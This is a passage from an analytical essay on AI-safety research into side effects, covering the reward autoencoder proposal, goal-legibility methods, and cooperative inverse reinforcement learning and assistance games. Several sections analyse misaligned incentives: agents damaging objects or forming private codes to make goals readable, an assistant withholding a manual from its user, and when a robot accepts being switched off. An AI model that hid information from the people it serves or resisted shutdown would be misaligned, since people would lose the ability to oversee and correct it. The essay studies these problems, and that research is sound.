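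The same argument applies to a robot that swaps the two destinations, taking the box to the door when rewarded for the shelf and to the shelf when rewarded for the door. A trained decoder would learn the swap and score perfectly. In the reconstructed objective, only the task return discourages this behavior. The task return also omits the vase, so neither term gives the agent a direct reason to protect it.

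Goal transparency could still prevent damage through human supervision rather than through the training itself. A person who sees early that the robot is heading for the shelf can stop it or move the vase. But she has to be watching and foresee the damage, and the robot has to let her intervene.

### Which goals the decoder considers

The decoder can only select from the rewards in the designer's set, and it weighs them by how often they occur, so both the set and the frequencies affect whether the vase survives. If one goal instead occurs 90% of the time in the first room, the fixed decoder gives that goal a 90% probability when the agent takes the shortcut. An agent with the common goal loses only 0.15 bits and scores about 9.5, so it takes the shortcut. An agent with the rare goal would score close to zero on the shortcut, so it takes its detour, which scores 8. The vase breaks in 90%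 of episodes, although the rooms and the returns have not changed.

Adding goals to the set can have the opposite effect, and this is probably the best case for the original conjecture. Suppose the designer includes rewards for breaking vases, each as likely as the ordinary goals. In the first room, the shortcut now fits three goals: the shelf, the door and breaking the vase. An agent with an ordinary goal would lose 1.58 bits by taking it and score about 5.2, so it prefers its detour. In the second room, knocking over a vase fits both an ordinary goal and the goal of breaking that vase. The agent would lose one bit, so the destructive path scores 5 while the safe aisle still scores 7. With a fixed decoder that sees the first half of the path, the agent now breaks a vase only if that is its actual goal, because side effects make the other goals harder to decode.

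However, this works only because the designer thought of vases. To protect the electrical socket and the walls too, she would have to add a reward for damaging each of them, which brings back the listing problem that the proposal was supposed to avoid.

She could instead fill the set with random reward functions over everything in the room, much as attainable utility preservation draws random auxiliary goals. Some of these rewards would favor a broken vase and others an open window, so the agent would have reason to avoid many conspicuous changes that its task didn't require, including welcome ones. The reward autoencoder would then behave much like an impact penalty and share some of its faults. It would still need a description of the room that distinguishes whole vases from broken ones.

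### Signaling and influence

The 2016 list that includes the reward autoencoder also includes penalizing influence, so a designer might want to use both. The best-known measure of influence is empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses, which is the largest mutual information between the two that any way of choosing the actions could achieve. Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. For example, a person locked in a small room has little empowerment but would have more with the key, even if they never used it.

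The reward autoencoder and empowerment share much of their mathematics. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) estimated empowerment with the same lower bound, using a decoder that predicts the agent's actions from the resulting state. The reward autoencoder would instead predict the agent's reward from its behavior.

They also conflict with each other. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that the information a path of states reveals about a goal cannot exceed empowerment. They were studying people's goals, but the reasoning also applies to a robot, because its goal too affects the room only through its actions. An agent with no influence over the visible state can't reveal its goal through that state, so the decoder has to fail if a designer penalizes influence strongly enough.

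With few goals, though, the two aims need not conflict. Telling eight goals apart takes three bits, while an agent that can make one of four moves at each of ten steps may have up to 10 × log₂ 4 = 20 bits of empowerment. The designer could cut most of that and still leave the three bits. The conflict becomes serious when there are very many goals, or when the agent can signal only by changing things the designer wants it to leave alone.

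A worse problem is that neither measure accounts for the size of an effect. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent with a button that cuts off the electricity to a million houses. Pressing it or not is a single choice, so it counts as only one bit of empowerment. One bit is also all an agent needs to show an observer which of two goals it has. An agent trained to be readable could press the button for one goal and not for the other, and it would get the highest possible score because the decoder could always identify the goal correctly.

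Amodei and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which someone in the room writes down everything the agent does. The agent then has maximum empowerment, because each of its actions leaves a distinct mark on paper, though its real impact may be tiny. A reward autoencoder could create this situation by itself, because an observer who took notes in the room would raise the empowerment that the other penalty was meant to reduce. The decoder's score also wouldn't prevent a problem that Amodei and colleagues warn about, in which an agent penalized for empowerment destroys a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

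### Possible repairs

Replacing the trained decoder with a person, or with a model of how people interpret behavior, would block most private codes. In the first room, it would also keep the agent from sending a signal by taking the shortcut for only one goal. It might help in the second room too, if people read a smashed vase as a sign of malice or malfunction rather than a clue to where the robot is going. The protection would then depend on people's expectations about vases, and the designer would need data on those expectations.

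Collecting people's guesses about the agent's goal during training is slow, but the agent can exploit a fixed model of those guesses. Training would push it toward any odd behavior that the model predicted people would understand, even if real people found it baffling. A wrong model of people can lead the agent to misread the person in a cooperative game, while with the reward autoencoder it may lead the person to misread the agent.

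In the two-room example, the decoder must also infer the goal from the early part of the path. If it sees the agent reach the goal, it can identify that goal whatever route the agent took, so the agent has no reason to prefer one route over another. Making the goal clear early lowers the task reward, here by two points per episode. The designer also has to decide when the decoder stops observing. The method doesn't protect a vase in the second half of the path, because the agent has already revealed its goal by the time it gets there. Rewarding correct predictions at every step, with more weight on the early ones, would make the cutoff less abrupt but would not remove this problem.

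A third repair is to add an impact penalty. With the original two goals and a fixed decoder, a penalty of just over 1 point per vase is enough to protect the vases in both rooms. In the second room, the penalty lowers the scores of the destructive paths below 7, so the agent returns to the aisle. The agent then does no damage, but its goal is unreadable for the first half of the path. The designer has to accept this because no route in that room is both safe and clear.

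The penalty also brings back the problem of defining impact and choosing a baseline. Lindner and colleagues point out that, with some baselines, an agent in a chaotic environment may either refuse to act or be free to cause damage, depending on the weight of the penalty. A penalty of just over 2 points would have protected the vases in both rooms without a decoder, a set of goals or a model of the observer. The decoder halves the penalty needed for these two rooms, but the agent still loses 2 points of task return in the first room, as it would with the larger penalty.

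## Methods that made goals readable for other purposes

Roboticists had a method for making a robot's goal easy to read from its movements three years before Amodei and colleagues described the reward autoencoder. Other researchers later trained agents to share or hide their goals, to signal arbitrary labels, or to lead a teammate who doesn't know the plan. Together, these projects built most of the parts a reward autoencoder needs. But the researchers wanted smoother teamwork, more varied skills or more trust from users, and only one of the projects measured anything close to a side effect.

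### Exaggerated reaching

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people tend to treat as one. Motion is legible if someone watching can quickly and confidently infer the goal. It is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. When two objects stand close together on a table, an arm that reaches straight for the right-hand one is predictable, but for much of the reach an observer can't tell which object it is reaching for. An arm that first swings out to the right is less predictable but more legible.

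Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for each. Every path ξ has a cost C, such as its total squared speed, which stands for what the observer expects the robot to keep low. The predictability score is exp(−C[ξ]). The legibility score is the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal G*, averaged over the path:

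legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early in the path. It could be the time remaining, for example. To get the probabilities, the robot assumes that the observer asks how wasteful the path so far would be for each goal:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−[cost so far + cheapest cost from here to G − cheapest cost from the start to G])

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lowest-cost path to either object has a cost of 5. If the robot starts straight toward the right-hand object, the best complete path from that start has a cost of 5 to the right-hand object and 5.2 to the left-hand one. An observer who began with even odds now gives the right-hand object a probability of 55%. If the robot instead starts by swinging out to the right, the costs are 5.5 and 7, and the probability is 82%. Swinging out makes the robot's goal clear early but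 adds 0.5 to the cost of its path.

In the terms of the reward autoencoder, this formula is a fixed decoder that processes the path as it unfolds and gives more weight to early guesses. The robot can exploit the decoder's errors, as it can with any fixed model of people. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) proved that in some scenes with two goals, the optimizer will push the path further and further from what anyone would expect. They therefore capped C. The cap, which they call a trust region, keeps the robot to paths for which the model of the observer is still believable.

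They tested the scores on people recruited online. In one study, 432 participants watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for an object. In the legibility part, participants stopped the video once they knew the goal, and earned more points for a correct answer the earlier they gave it. They averaged 6.75 points on legible paths and 5.73 on predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for guessing at random moments. The difference between the two types of path was statistically significant, but the effect was small.

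The other participants rated how well each path matched what they had expected. The predictable path scored higher for the dot and the human but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected of HERB, each gave a different reason. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. A designer who uses a model of people as the decoder may therefore need a different model for each person.

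Another study, with 320 participants, varied the cap on C. Legibility rose until the cap reached 40 and then leveled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated path, with a cap of 320, were less confident about the goal than those who saw the path with a cap of 40, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object.

None of these studies measured side effects, but an example in the 2014 paper is relevant to them. Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle to the scene and a penalty in C for coming close to it. The predictable path kept well clear of the obstacle, but the legible path passed much closer, because moving to that side made it clearer that the robot was going for the goal on the right. The reconstructed objective fails in the same way in the room with a safe shared aisle, where an agent takes a more destructive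 route to show where it is going. A cap on C limits how close the robot can get to the obstacle, but only because the designer included the obstacle in C, and it would not protect a vase that she left out.

### Showing people the right examples

A robot can also make its goal clear without changing how it behaves, by choosing the situations in which people see it. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this with a simulated self-driving car in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*. Its reward was a weighted sum of five features, including distance to the other car and acceleration. Seeing the car cut in front of another car reveals much more about these weights than seeing it change lanes on an empty road. This reverses the roles in CIRL, where the human demonstrates and the robot infers θ.

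The method searches 21,216 highway situations for a short sequence that makes the true θ as probable as possible to a viewer:

maximize over situations E₁, …, Eₙ: P(θ* | the car's best path in each)

The result depends on how the viewer reasons. A perfect reasoner needs only one example, because in at least one situation every other θ under consideration would produce an at least slightly different path. People can't spot such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tried several models of an imperfect viewer. The most successful assumes that people rule out a θ only if its path would look clearly different from the one they saw.

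The main comparison included the 161 of 191 recruits who passed an attention check. Each participant watched the chosen examples and then predicted which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations. People taught with the best imperfect-viewer model did significantly better than people shown the single example that would be enough for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025). This is direct evidence that behavior can be enough for a machine to identify a goal perfectly and still leave a person unsure.

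The same model did not significantly beat a typical random selection of eight situations (p = 0.23). Participants who had seen the car merge in front of others, but never behind, tended to assume it always merged in front. Once the researchers added examples that covered every such maneuver, the method did significantly beat the random selection, though only just (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

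The study didn't measure side effects, and the method can't reduce them directly because it doesn't change how the car drives. It might let an owner notice a bad trade-off before it does damage. But Huang and colleagues assume that the viewer already knows which features matter, and the search only selects situations that distinguish between weights on those features. If a household robot's reward has no term for vases, nothing in the search favors a room with a vase in it.

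### Helping a teammate who doesn't know the goal

Strouse and colleagues did without a model of the observer and rewarded the agent for the information itself. Their agent, Alice, maximizes

E[task reward] + β · I(A; G | S)

where the second term is the mutual information between her action A and her goal G, given the state S. A positive β makes her share the goal and a negative one makes her hide it. To calculate the information, the researchers average Alice's policies over all her goals, which gives the habit she would show to someone who didn't know what she was after. The information is then the average divergence between her policy for the current goal and this habit:

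I(A; G | S) = E[D(π_g ‖ π₀)]

Here π_g is the policy for goal g and π₀ is the habit. A change in Alice's policy affects this average by altering both how far her action departs from the habit in the current state and which states she reaches later, where she may have more or less opportunity to reveal her goal. The training rule has a term for each effect. The term for later states treats the divergence as extra reward, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can handle it without a model of the environment.

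A second version replaces the action information with I(S; G), the information Alice's states carry about her goal. This version suits an observer who can't see her actions. Alice earns a bonus for states she visits more often under the current goal than on average, and training also makes those states rarer under her other goals. The algorithm has to count visits to every state, which is practical only in a small world.

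The test used a five-by-five grid with a possible goal in each of the top corners. When Alice was trying to share the goal, her first step was usually toward the correct side, which revealed it. When she was trying to hide the goal, she went straight up for as long as she could before turning. The researchers then froze her policy and trained a second agent, Bob, who had to work out the goal by watching her. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she shared it.

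Alice gave up no reward by sharing here, since sharing only affected her choice between equally short routes. In another game, agents needed a key to open a door. From about half of her starting positions, the hiding Alice took a longer route to a master key that fitted both doors. The sharing Alice took the shortest path, as did an Alice with no information term. The experiments therefore show an agent giving up reward to hide its goal, but not to reveal it. A vase on the shortest path would require Alice to give up reward to reveal her goal, and neither game contained anything like a vase.

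Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, examined whether a leader that makes its objective clearer helps the whole team. The legible leader's reward at each step is the probability that an observer would assign to its true objective after seeing only the current state and action. In their example, a leader heading for a gold apple stays as far as it can from the other apples. The follower uses Bayesian inference to work out which objective comes next.

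In a foraging task, two agents had to collect six food items in an order that only the leader knew, and neither could pick up an item alone. Faria and colleagues ran about 250 simulations with each kind of leader on each of seven grid sizes. Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps on five grid sizes and did about as well as the other teams on the remaining two. On the three largest grids, followers of a legible leader identified each item roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner.

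The benefit was less consistent when two hunters had to catch seven fleeing prey. On a 10-by-10 grid, the team with a legible leader needed about 90 steps and the ordinary team about 113. On the two larger grids, the teams' hunting times did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that the ordinary leader's more direct pursuit left the prey less chance to cluster. Whether a detour that makes a goal clear saves time overall therefore depends on the task. The study measured only the steps needed to finish and to infer the objective, not what the agents disturbed on the way.

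### Labels instead of rewards

The closest relative of the reward autoencoder as a piece of machinery is VALOR, from Achiam and colleagues. One of its four authors was Dario Amodei, a lead author of the 2016 agenda. VALOR trains a policy and a decoder together to maximize

E[log P_D(c | τ)] + β · H(π | c)

The first term rewards the policy when the decoder D can recover a label c from the path τ. The second rewards randomness in the agent's actions, which helps the agent explore. But c is an arbitrary label rather than a reward function, and the objective has no task return.

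Besides hiding actions from the decoder, Achiam and colleagues showed it only the changes between eleven evenly spaced snapshots of the path, so it can't distinguish two ways of standing still. This blocks one easy way for the agent to encode labels, by holding a different pose for each.

Training with many labels from the start worked poorly, so Achiam and colleagues began with a few and added more whenever the decoder gave the right label a probability of about 86%. If K is the current number of labels, the next number is 1.5 × K + 1, rounded down, up to a fixed maximum. For example, 26 labels would increase to 40.

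With this curriculum, a simple point moving around a plane learned hundreds of behaviors that its decoder could tell apart. The researchers caution that these may just be finer divisions of behaviors it had already learned. A simulated hand mastered 64 labels in under 2,000 rounds of training. Some of its behaviors, such as pointing, looked natural, while others would have been painful for a person.

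A simulated humanoid called "toddler" did much worse. After 15,000 rounds it had learned only 40 behaviors, and they looked extremely unnatural. Achiam and colleagues blame the objective, which rewards only information and so does not favor the movements people consider natural, a tiny part of everything a complex body can do. The same reasoning applies to careful behavior in a cluttered room. Most of the distinguishable ways to cross the room are probably not careful, and the decoder does not favor the ones that are.

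The team also tried replacing the decoder with random reward functions as a baseline, but had serious trouble training agents on them. This may matter for the suggestion that a designer could fill a reward autoencoder's set of goals with random rewards. The researchers did not measure side effects in any of the experiments. They recorded how far the walking and swimming robots traveled and how often one of them turned in a circle.

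### Avoiding other agents' colors

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, came nearest to a side-effect test, although they weren't looking for one. They started with several policies that had already been trained for different goals, and changed how the agent chooses between actions. An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a), the total reward it expects after taking action a in state s. Theirs picks the action with the highest

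Q(s, a) + α · log P(π | s, a)

where P(π | s, a) is the probability that an observer would assign to the agent's actual policy π after seeing that action. The added term is the decoder's score from the reconstructed objective, applied one step at a time. The observer is a copy of the agent's own network that initially considers every policy equally likely. No people took part.

In the main experiment, the agent traveled through tunnels 12 cells wide that contained obstacles and patches of four colors. It earned 1 point for each step on its own color and lost 10 for hitting an obstacle, which also ended the run. The other three colors were worth nothing to it, but each was the goal of another policy that the observer considered possible. Persiani and Hellström measured the share of the available reward that the agent collected for its own color and, incidentally, for each of the others, averaged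 over 200 runs.

| Weight on legibility (α) | Share of own color's reward | Share of other colors' reward | Runs without hitting an obstacle | Observer's average probability for the actual policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 99% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 95% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 96% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 92% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 87% | 0.51 |

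The agent had no penalty for stepping on other colors, but it largely learned to avoid them once it had to make its goal clear. With α at 1, it collected about half as much of the other colors' reward as before and lost little of its own. If the patches had been things the agent could damage, such as flower beds, this would closely resemble the effect that Amodei and colleagues conjectured.

However, the agent avoided those patches only because the observer was considering policies that sought them out. To protect a vase this way, the designer would again have to think of vases in advance.

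The obstacle results suggest the opposite. Failed runs rose from 1% to 13% as α went from 0 to 5, even though the agent's own reward heavily penalized hitting an obstacle. Persiani and Hellström explain that strong regularization overrides the original policy. Part of the reason may be that an agent would dodge an obstacle whatever color it was after, so an observer learns nothing about its goal from seeing it do so. The legibility term doesn't reward care that every goal requires, such as keeping a vase intact while doing the chores.

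*The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) reprints these results within a more general framework, without new measurements of legibility. The new part lets the agent highlight the cells that best explain its choice. In a few sample tunnels, the agent highlighted its own color and the obstacles but not the other colors, because highlighting those would have suggested a different goal. The framework also covers earlier work in which a robot announced parts of its plan in words. In a user study, people guessed the robot's intention much faster when it began with the most informative actions than when it listed the steps in order or in reverse.

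### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have trained a reward autoencoder and counted its side effects. A search of preprints for the proposal's name found no such test, though one could exist under a different name, since none of the methods described here uses the term "reward autoencoder". The tunnel experiment is an imperfect substitute because it used a fixed observer instead of training one, and because everything the agent learned to avoid was somebody's goal.

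Huang and colleagues suggested that robots might also explain their objectives in language, which agents built on language models can now do. But such an agent can state its task accurately without mentioning the vase, and the reasoning it shows may leave out what determined its choice.

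## Why neither proposal became a research program on side effects

Nobody appears to have tested the reward autoencoder on side effects, and CIRL has had only a few such tests, including inverse reward design and delayed specification games. Researchers kept extending CIRL from 2017 to 2026, but most of them studied when a robot would accept being switched off, how people teach robots, or how to solve the CIRL game.

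### What assistance-game researchers studied instead

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017) asks when a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for her to approve or stop the action. If the action is worth u to her and switching off is worth zero, the robot expects

- E[u] from acting,
- 0 from switching off,
- E[max(u, 0)] from waiting.

If she judges correctly and we ignore the demand on her attention, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because she stops exactly the actions that would hurt her. In the vase example, the direct path is worth 10 if she doesn't value the vase, −10 if she does, and 0 if she stops the robot from taking it. If the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that she values the vase, the expected value is 9 for acting and 9.5 for waiting.

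In his 2021 interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said the paper came partly from debates his adviser, Stuart Russell, was having about the risks of AI. The objection that people could simply turn a system off kept coming up.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues later dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the assistant knows. In one example, an assistant writes code to delete files for a user whose operating system is equally likely to be old or new. Only the user knows which system she has, and only the assistant knows which system the code fits. Code that fits has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Code for the new system crashes the old one, for a payoff of −5, while code for the old system fails harmlessly on the new one, for −1. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the pair averages 1. If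 it runs code for the old system at once and asks only about code for the new one, they average 1.75. The best assistant therefore asks only when the code could crash the computer.

Two papers on teaching used cooking games. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person who wants a particular dish and a robot that must infer which from her steps. With four possible recipes and a person who usually picked the best step, the pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time when she chose her steps to be informative and the robot expected this, compared with 46% under ordinary IRL. The advantage nearly disappeared when her choices were very erratic, at 29% against 24%.

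A year later, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* made such games much faster to solve. The original method searched through every possible list of instructions for the human. Because the human knows her own θ, the new method can take a candidate plan for the robot and calculate her best action for each θ. With three recipes, this cut the solving time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four or more, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second.

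The next two papers questioned the setup. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) dropped the assumption that the person already knows what she likes. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) compared assistance with methods that first learn a reward function and then optimize it. In Garber and colleagues' summary, an assistant that learns and acts under a single policy can develop useful habits, such as asking questions, without being programmed to.

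*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) shows that an assistant that shares a person's goals would sometimes hide information from her. Suppose she has to choose between two options for a terminal command. A short summary tells her which is better, while the full manual also tells her by how much. The better option is worth either 1 or 7 more than the other, with equal probability, and she makes more mistakes when the difference looks small. With only the summary, she acts on the average difference, 4. At one setting of her error rate, she then gains an average of about 3.93 over the worse option, compared with 3.86 if she reads the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual.

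The largest test so far, in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), used a version of the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. There are about 10^400 possible houses, while earlier work had considered fewer than 20 goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

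A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly at this because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so the assistant learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the house and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to search through possible plans. With a simulated person, its assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

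In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, turned to what an efficient algorithm can guarantee. A person and an assistant play the same short game many times, and her preference may change from round to round. The researchers measure the shortfall

α · (best total reward from any fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

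With their algorithms and α = 1 − 1/e (about 63%), this shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. Finding the best pair by brute force is infeasible, because 20 possible preferences and ten actions for each player already give 10^30 pairs. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can give such a guarantee for a larger α unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

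### Where damage would have shown up

None of these works appears to have measured incidental damage separately from the shared reward. The table shows what each one measured and where any damage would have appeared.

| Work | What the score counted | Where damage would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Garber and colleagues | Expected payoff | In the payoff, for example as the −5 for a crash |
| Fisac and colleagues | Right dish cooked | Only if it spoiled the dish |
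| *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update* | Solving time and right dishes | Only if it spoiled the dish |
| *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* | Reward from the chosen options | Nowhere, since a choice leaves no lasting change |
| Emmons and colleagues | Value of the person's choice | Only through worse choices |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | House completed, human actions, ratings | As wrong blocks, at one point each |
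| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | Total reward | Within a single round |

The Minecraft game has enough objects for an assistant to do real damage. But the blueprint specifies every cell, including the empty ones, so the reward covers every stray block and no change can count as a side effect. Mistakes are also easy to undo. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, the person broke one block, and the assistant removed the others. Learning from corrections in this way works much less well when the damage is permanent, as with a broken vase.

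The 2026 guarantee protects a vase even less. Unlike the agent in the original CIRL game, this assistant sees the reward after each round, so it can learn a vase's value by breaking it, and the damage does not carry over to the next round.

A guarantee about total reward also permits a lot of damage. Suppose we rescale the payoffs from the vase example to lie between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires. Breaking a vase the person values is then worth 0, taking the detour is worth 0.9, and taking the direct path when she doesn't value the vase is worth 1. If she values the vase in 5% of rounds, a robot that always takes the direct path averages 0.95, while the best pair of policies averages 0.995. The robot breaks every vase she values and still gets 95% of the best possible total, far above the 63% threshold. It would stay above the threshold even if she valued the vase in 39% of rounds.

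### If the agent learns everything that matters

The side-effects problem may have become part of the work on assistance games. An agent that knew everything a person wanted would already know which side effects to avoid, such as breaking a vase, so a separate research program on side effects would add nothing.

The 2018 paper on faster solutions comes close to saying that a shared reward covers side effects. It cites the 2016 agenda and argues that sharing the person's reward gives the robot an "incentive to mitigate and avoid unintended consequences from misspecified rewards". Its experiments measure solving time and cooking performance, not side effects. If researchers assumed that the shared reward covered side effects, they had little reason to measure them separately, but this is an inference from what they left out.

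Hadfield-Menell's own account doesn't support the idea that reward inference fully absorbed the problem of side effects. When Filan asked how side effects relate to inverse reward design, he answered that side effects are a problem and inverse reward design is a solution, and that he wasn't sure they matched. He often reads side-effect examples as cases in which a designer wrote a reward for a simpler environment where the harmful action wasn't possible. Inverse reward design suits those cases. But he considered methods that preserve the ability to restore things a separate class, and he didn't want to rule them out. By then he had also worked with Turner on attainable utility preservation, an impact penalty, which suggests he didn't think CIRL made such penalties redundant.

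He also gave a reason an assistant might need restraint of its own. People can convey only so much about their goals, because they can't imagine every situation and thinking takes effort. He suggested balancing this limit against risks such as how quickly a system changes the world. On this view, an assistant should change little if it doesn't know much about what people want, which is close to the reasoning behind an impact penalty.

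The absorption argument holds if θ includes everything the person cares about, but Hadfield-Menell regarded missing features as a central problem. His example was Facebook, which could measure how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it. He said companies take a long time to discover such gaps and to build the missing measure into the system. Side effects such as a broken vase would often happen well before then.

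### Impact penalties were easier to test

Another explanation is that impact penalties were easier to build and test. An impact penalty needs a baseline and a way to compare two states, but it doesn't need a model of a person. Researchers could also run a new penalty on the box level in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which has its own hidden score, and report a number. Turner and his coauthors used this level in 2022, and researchers were still using it in 2026.

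To run a CIRL agent on the same level, a researcher would first have to add a simulated person, and the result would depend mostly on how the researcher made her behave. If she walks around the box whenever pushing it would leave it stuck, the agent will probably learn to avoid getting it stuck. If she never goes near the box, the agent learns nothing about it.

Building a realistic model of a person is also a lot of work. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models of how they play. Models that only maximized reward were far too good at the game. One finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The models that played most like people combined imitation with planning.

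This explanation is mostly an inference, although it fits Leike and colleagues' reason for leaving multi-agent problems out of their suite. It is also incomplete, because assistance-game researchers built their own test beds, including a kitchen and a Minecraft world. By 2019, Shah and colleagues had published their rooms with vases, toy trains and a simulated resident. CIRL researchers could have adapted those rooms with modest effort, but apparently nobody did.

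### The cost of inference

The researchers involved have mostly cited the difficulty of the work. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool for stating assumptions about people and machines and studying what follows. He thought building the formalism into near-term systems would be easy and useful, but he didn't expect it to meaningfully reduce the risk from very advanced AI. The inference methods of the time could not track the right kinds of uncertainty about goals.

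Laidlaw and colleagues ask why assistance games remain so little studied despite their advantages. They name two obstacles that had seemed insurmountable in complex settings. The assistant must plan while uncertain about the reward, which is computationally intractable in general, and it needs an accurate model of how people respond.

Side effects make the first obstacle worse. If a room contains 20 objects and the person may or may not care about each, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible values of θ before the designer has specified anything about the task. If the person had just two actions, the original method would have to consider 2 to the power of a million lists of instructions. The 2018 method avoids the lists but still has to handle a million values of θ. Researchers who wanted a game they could solve exactly therefore had good reason to include only a few recipes and leave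 out the other objects in the kitchen.

CIRL becomes harder when people are unsure of their own preferences. The robot ordinarily needs a belief about what the person wants, but if she is still learning what she wants, it also needs a belief about her belief. The 2019 bandit paper trained recurrent neural networks, which can keep track of past events without calculating either belief explicitly. This was possible partly because the problem involved only a handful of options.

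*AssistanceZero* is partial evidence against the claim that inference was too hard. Its network predicts which type of block belongs in each cell instead of listing 10^400 houses, so the work grows only with the number of cells. A household robot could perhaps predict the value of each object in the same way. But Laidlaw and colleagues could train their network on a dataset of houses with known blueprints, and no comparable dataset records what people care about in their living rooms.

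The timing also suggests that computation wasn't the only obstacle. The 2026 learning paper cites the 2025 Minecraft result, but its guarantees are about reward. This is weak evidence, since only a year separates the two. But an experiment with one vase and a few dozen values of θ was feasible by 2018 at the latest, so difficulty doesn't explain why nobody ran one, even if it can explain why nobody built a careful household robot with CIRL.

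### Training on human preferences took over

By 2022, most developers had settled on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a simpler way to make AI systems do what people want. People compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model trains to score well on those predictions. Laidlaw and colleagues describe RLHF, together with pretraining and fine-tuning on examples, as the dominant way to train general assistants.

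RLHF uses one idea from CIRL, that people's judgments should supply the goal, but omits most of the game. No human acts alongside the assistant during training, and the assistant doesn't maintain an explicit belief about what its user wants. Emmons and colleagues note that one can view RLHF as an algorithm for solving assistance games, and in that sense researchers adopted a cruder version of CIRL instead of the full formalism.

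Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training for highly rated single responses discourages an assistant from asking clarifying questions. The same training can also miss side effects if the raters see only the agent's answer. A rater who reads that the tests now pass may not notice that the agent deleted a function another team was using.

Displacement by RLHF fits the period after 2022 well. RLHF also gave researchers who cared about alignment a method they could apply to the most capable models, while CIRL papers still used small environments and simulated people. But displacement can't explain the first six years. In a 2021 interview, before RLHF became the default, Hadfield-Menell was most excited about modeling how hard people think before they act, and he did not list protecting objects outside the task among the next steps.

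Another possibility is that the theory stopped producing results other people could use. A theorem that a person does better by teaching helps an engineer only if real people teach the way the theorem assumes, and the evidence on that was mixed. If so, the theory might have faded even without a competitor. This explanation is hard to separate from displacement by a competitor, because researchers tend to leave a less fruitful approach when a better one appears.

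### The autoencoder had no paper and no group

Nobody seems to have written about why the reward autoencoder did not become a research program on side effects, so any explanation here is inference.

Amodei and colleagues described the reward autoencoder in three sentences, without an objective function. Anyone who wanted to build one had to decide what the decoder sees, which goals it considers and how much task reward the agent should give up. The CIRL paper appeared the same month with a definition, theorems and an experiment, so students could start by relaxing one of its assumptions, and several did.

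CIRL also had an institutional base at the University of California, Berkeley, where Russell worked. Every assistance-game work described here, from the off-switch game to the 2026 algorithms, had authors there. Emmons and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues all acknowledge support from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. This institutional support may be the simplest reason CIRL grew and the autoencoder didn't. A fairly small group was choosing the questions, which may also help explain why CIRL grew in some directions and not others.

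Doubts about the incentives may also have put people off. An agent trained to reveal its goal may break a vase to do so, or agree on a private code with its decoder. Assistance-game researchers found the same weakness when a person signals her goal to a robot. Hadfield-Menell described a person who encodes her preferences as arbitrary moves in a maze that the robot decodes. This can convey almost any amount of information, but a small mismatch between the two codes could leave the robot working against her. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue button to ask for a red object, which works perfectly as long as the robot shares the convention.

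There is no sign, however, that anyone worked through these problems in 2016 and rejected the autoencoder because of them. Amodei helped develop VALOR two years later, so at least one of the people who proposed the autoencoder knew the techniques involved. Most likely, the idea was never developed far enough for its flaws to matter.

### What developers do now

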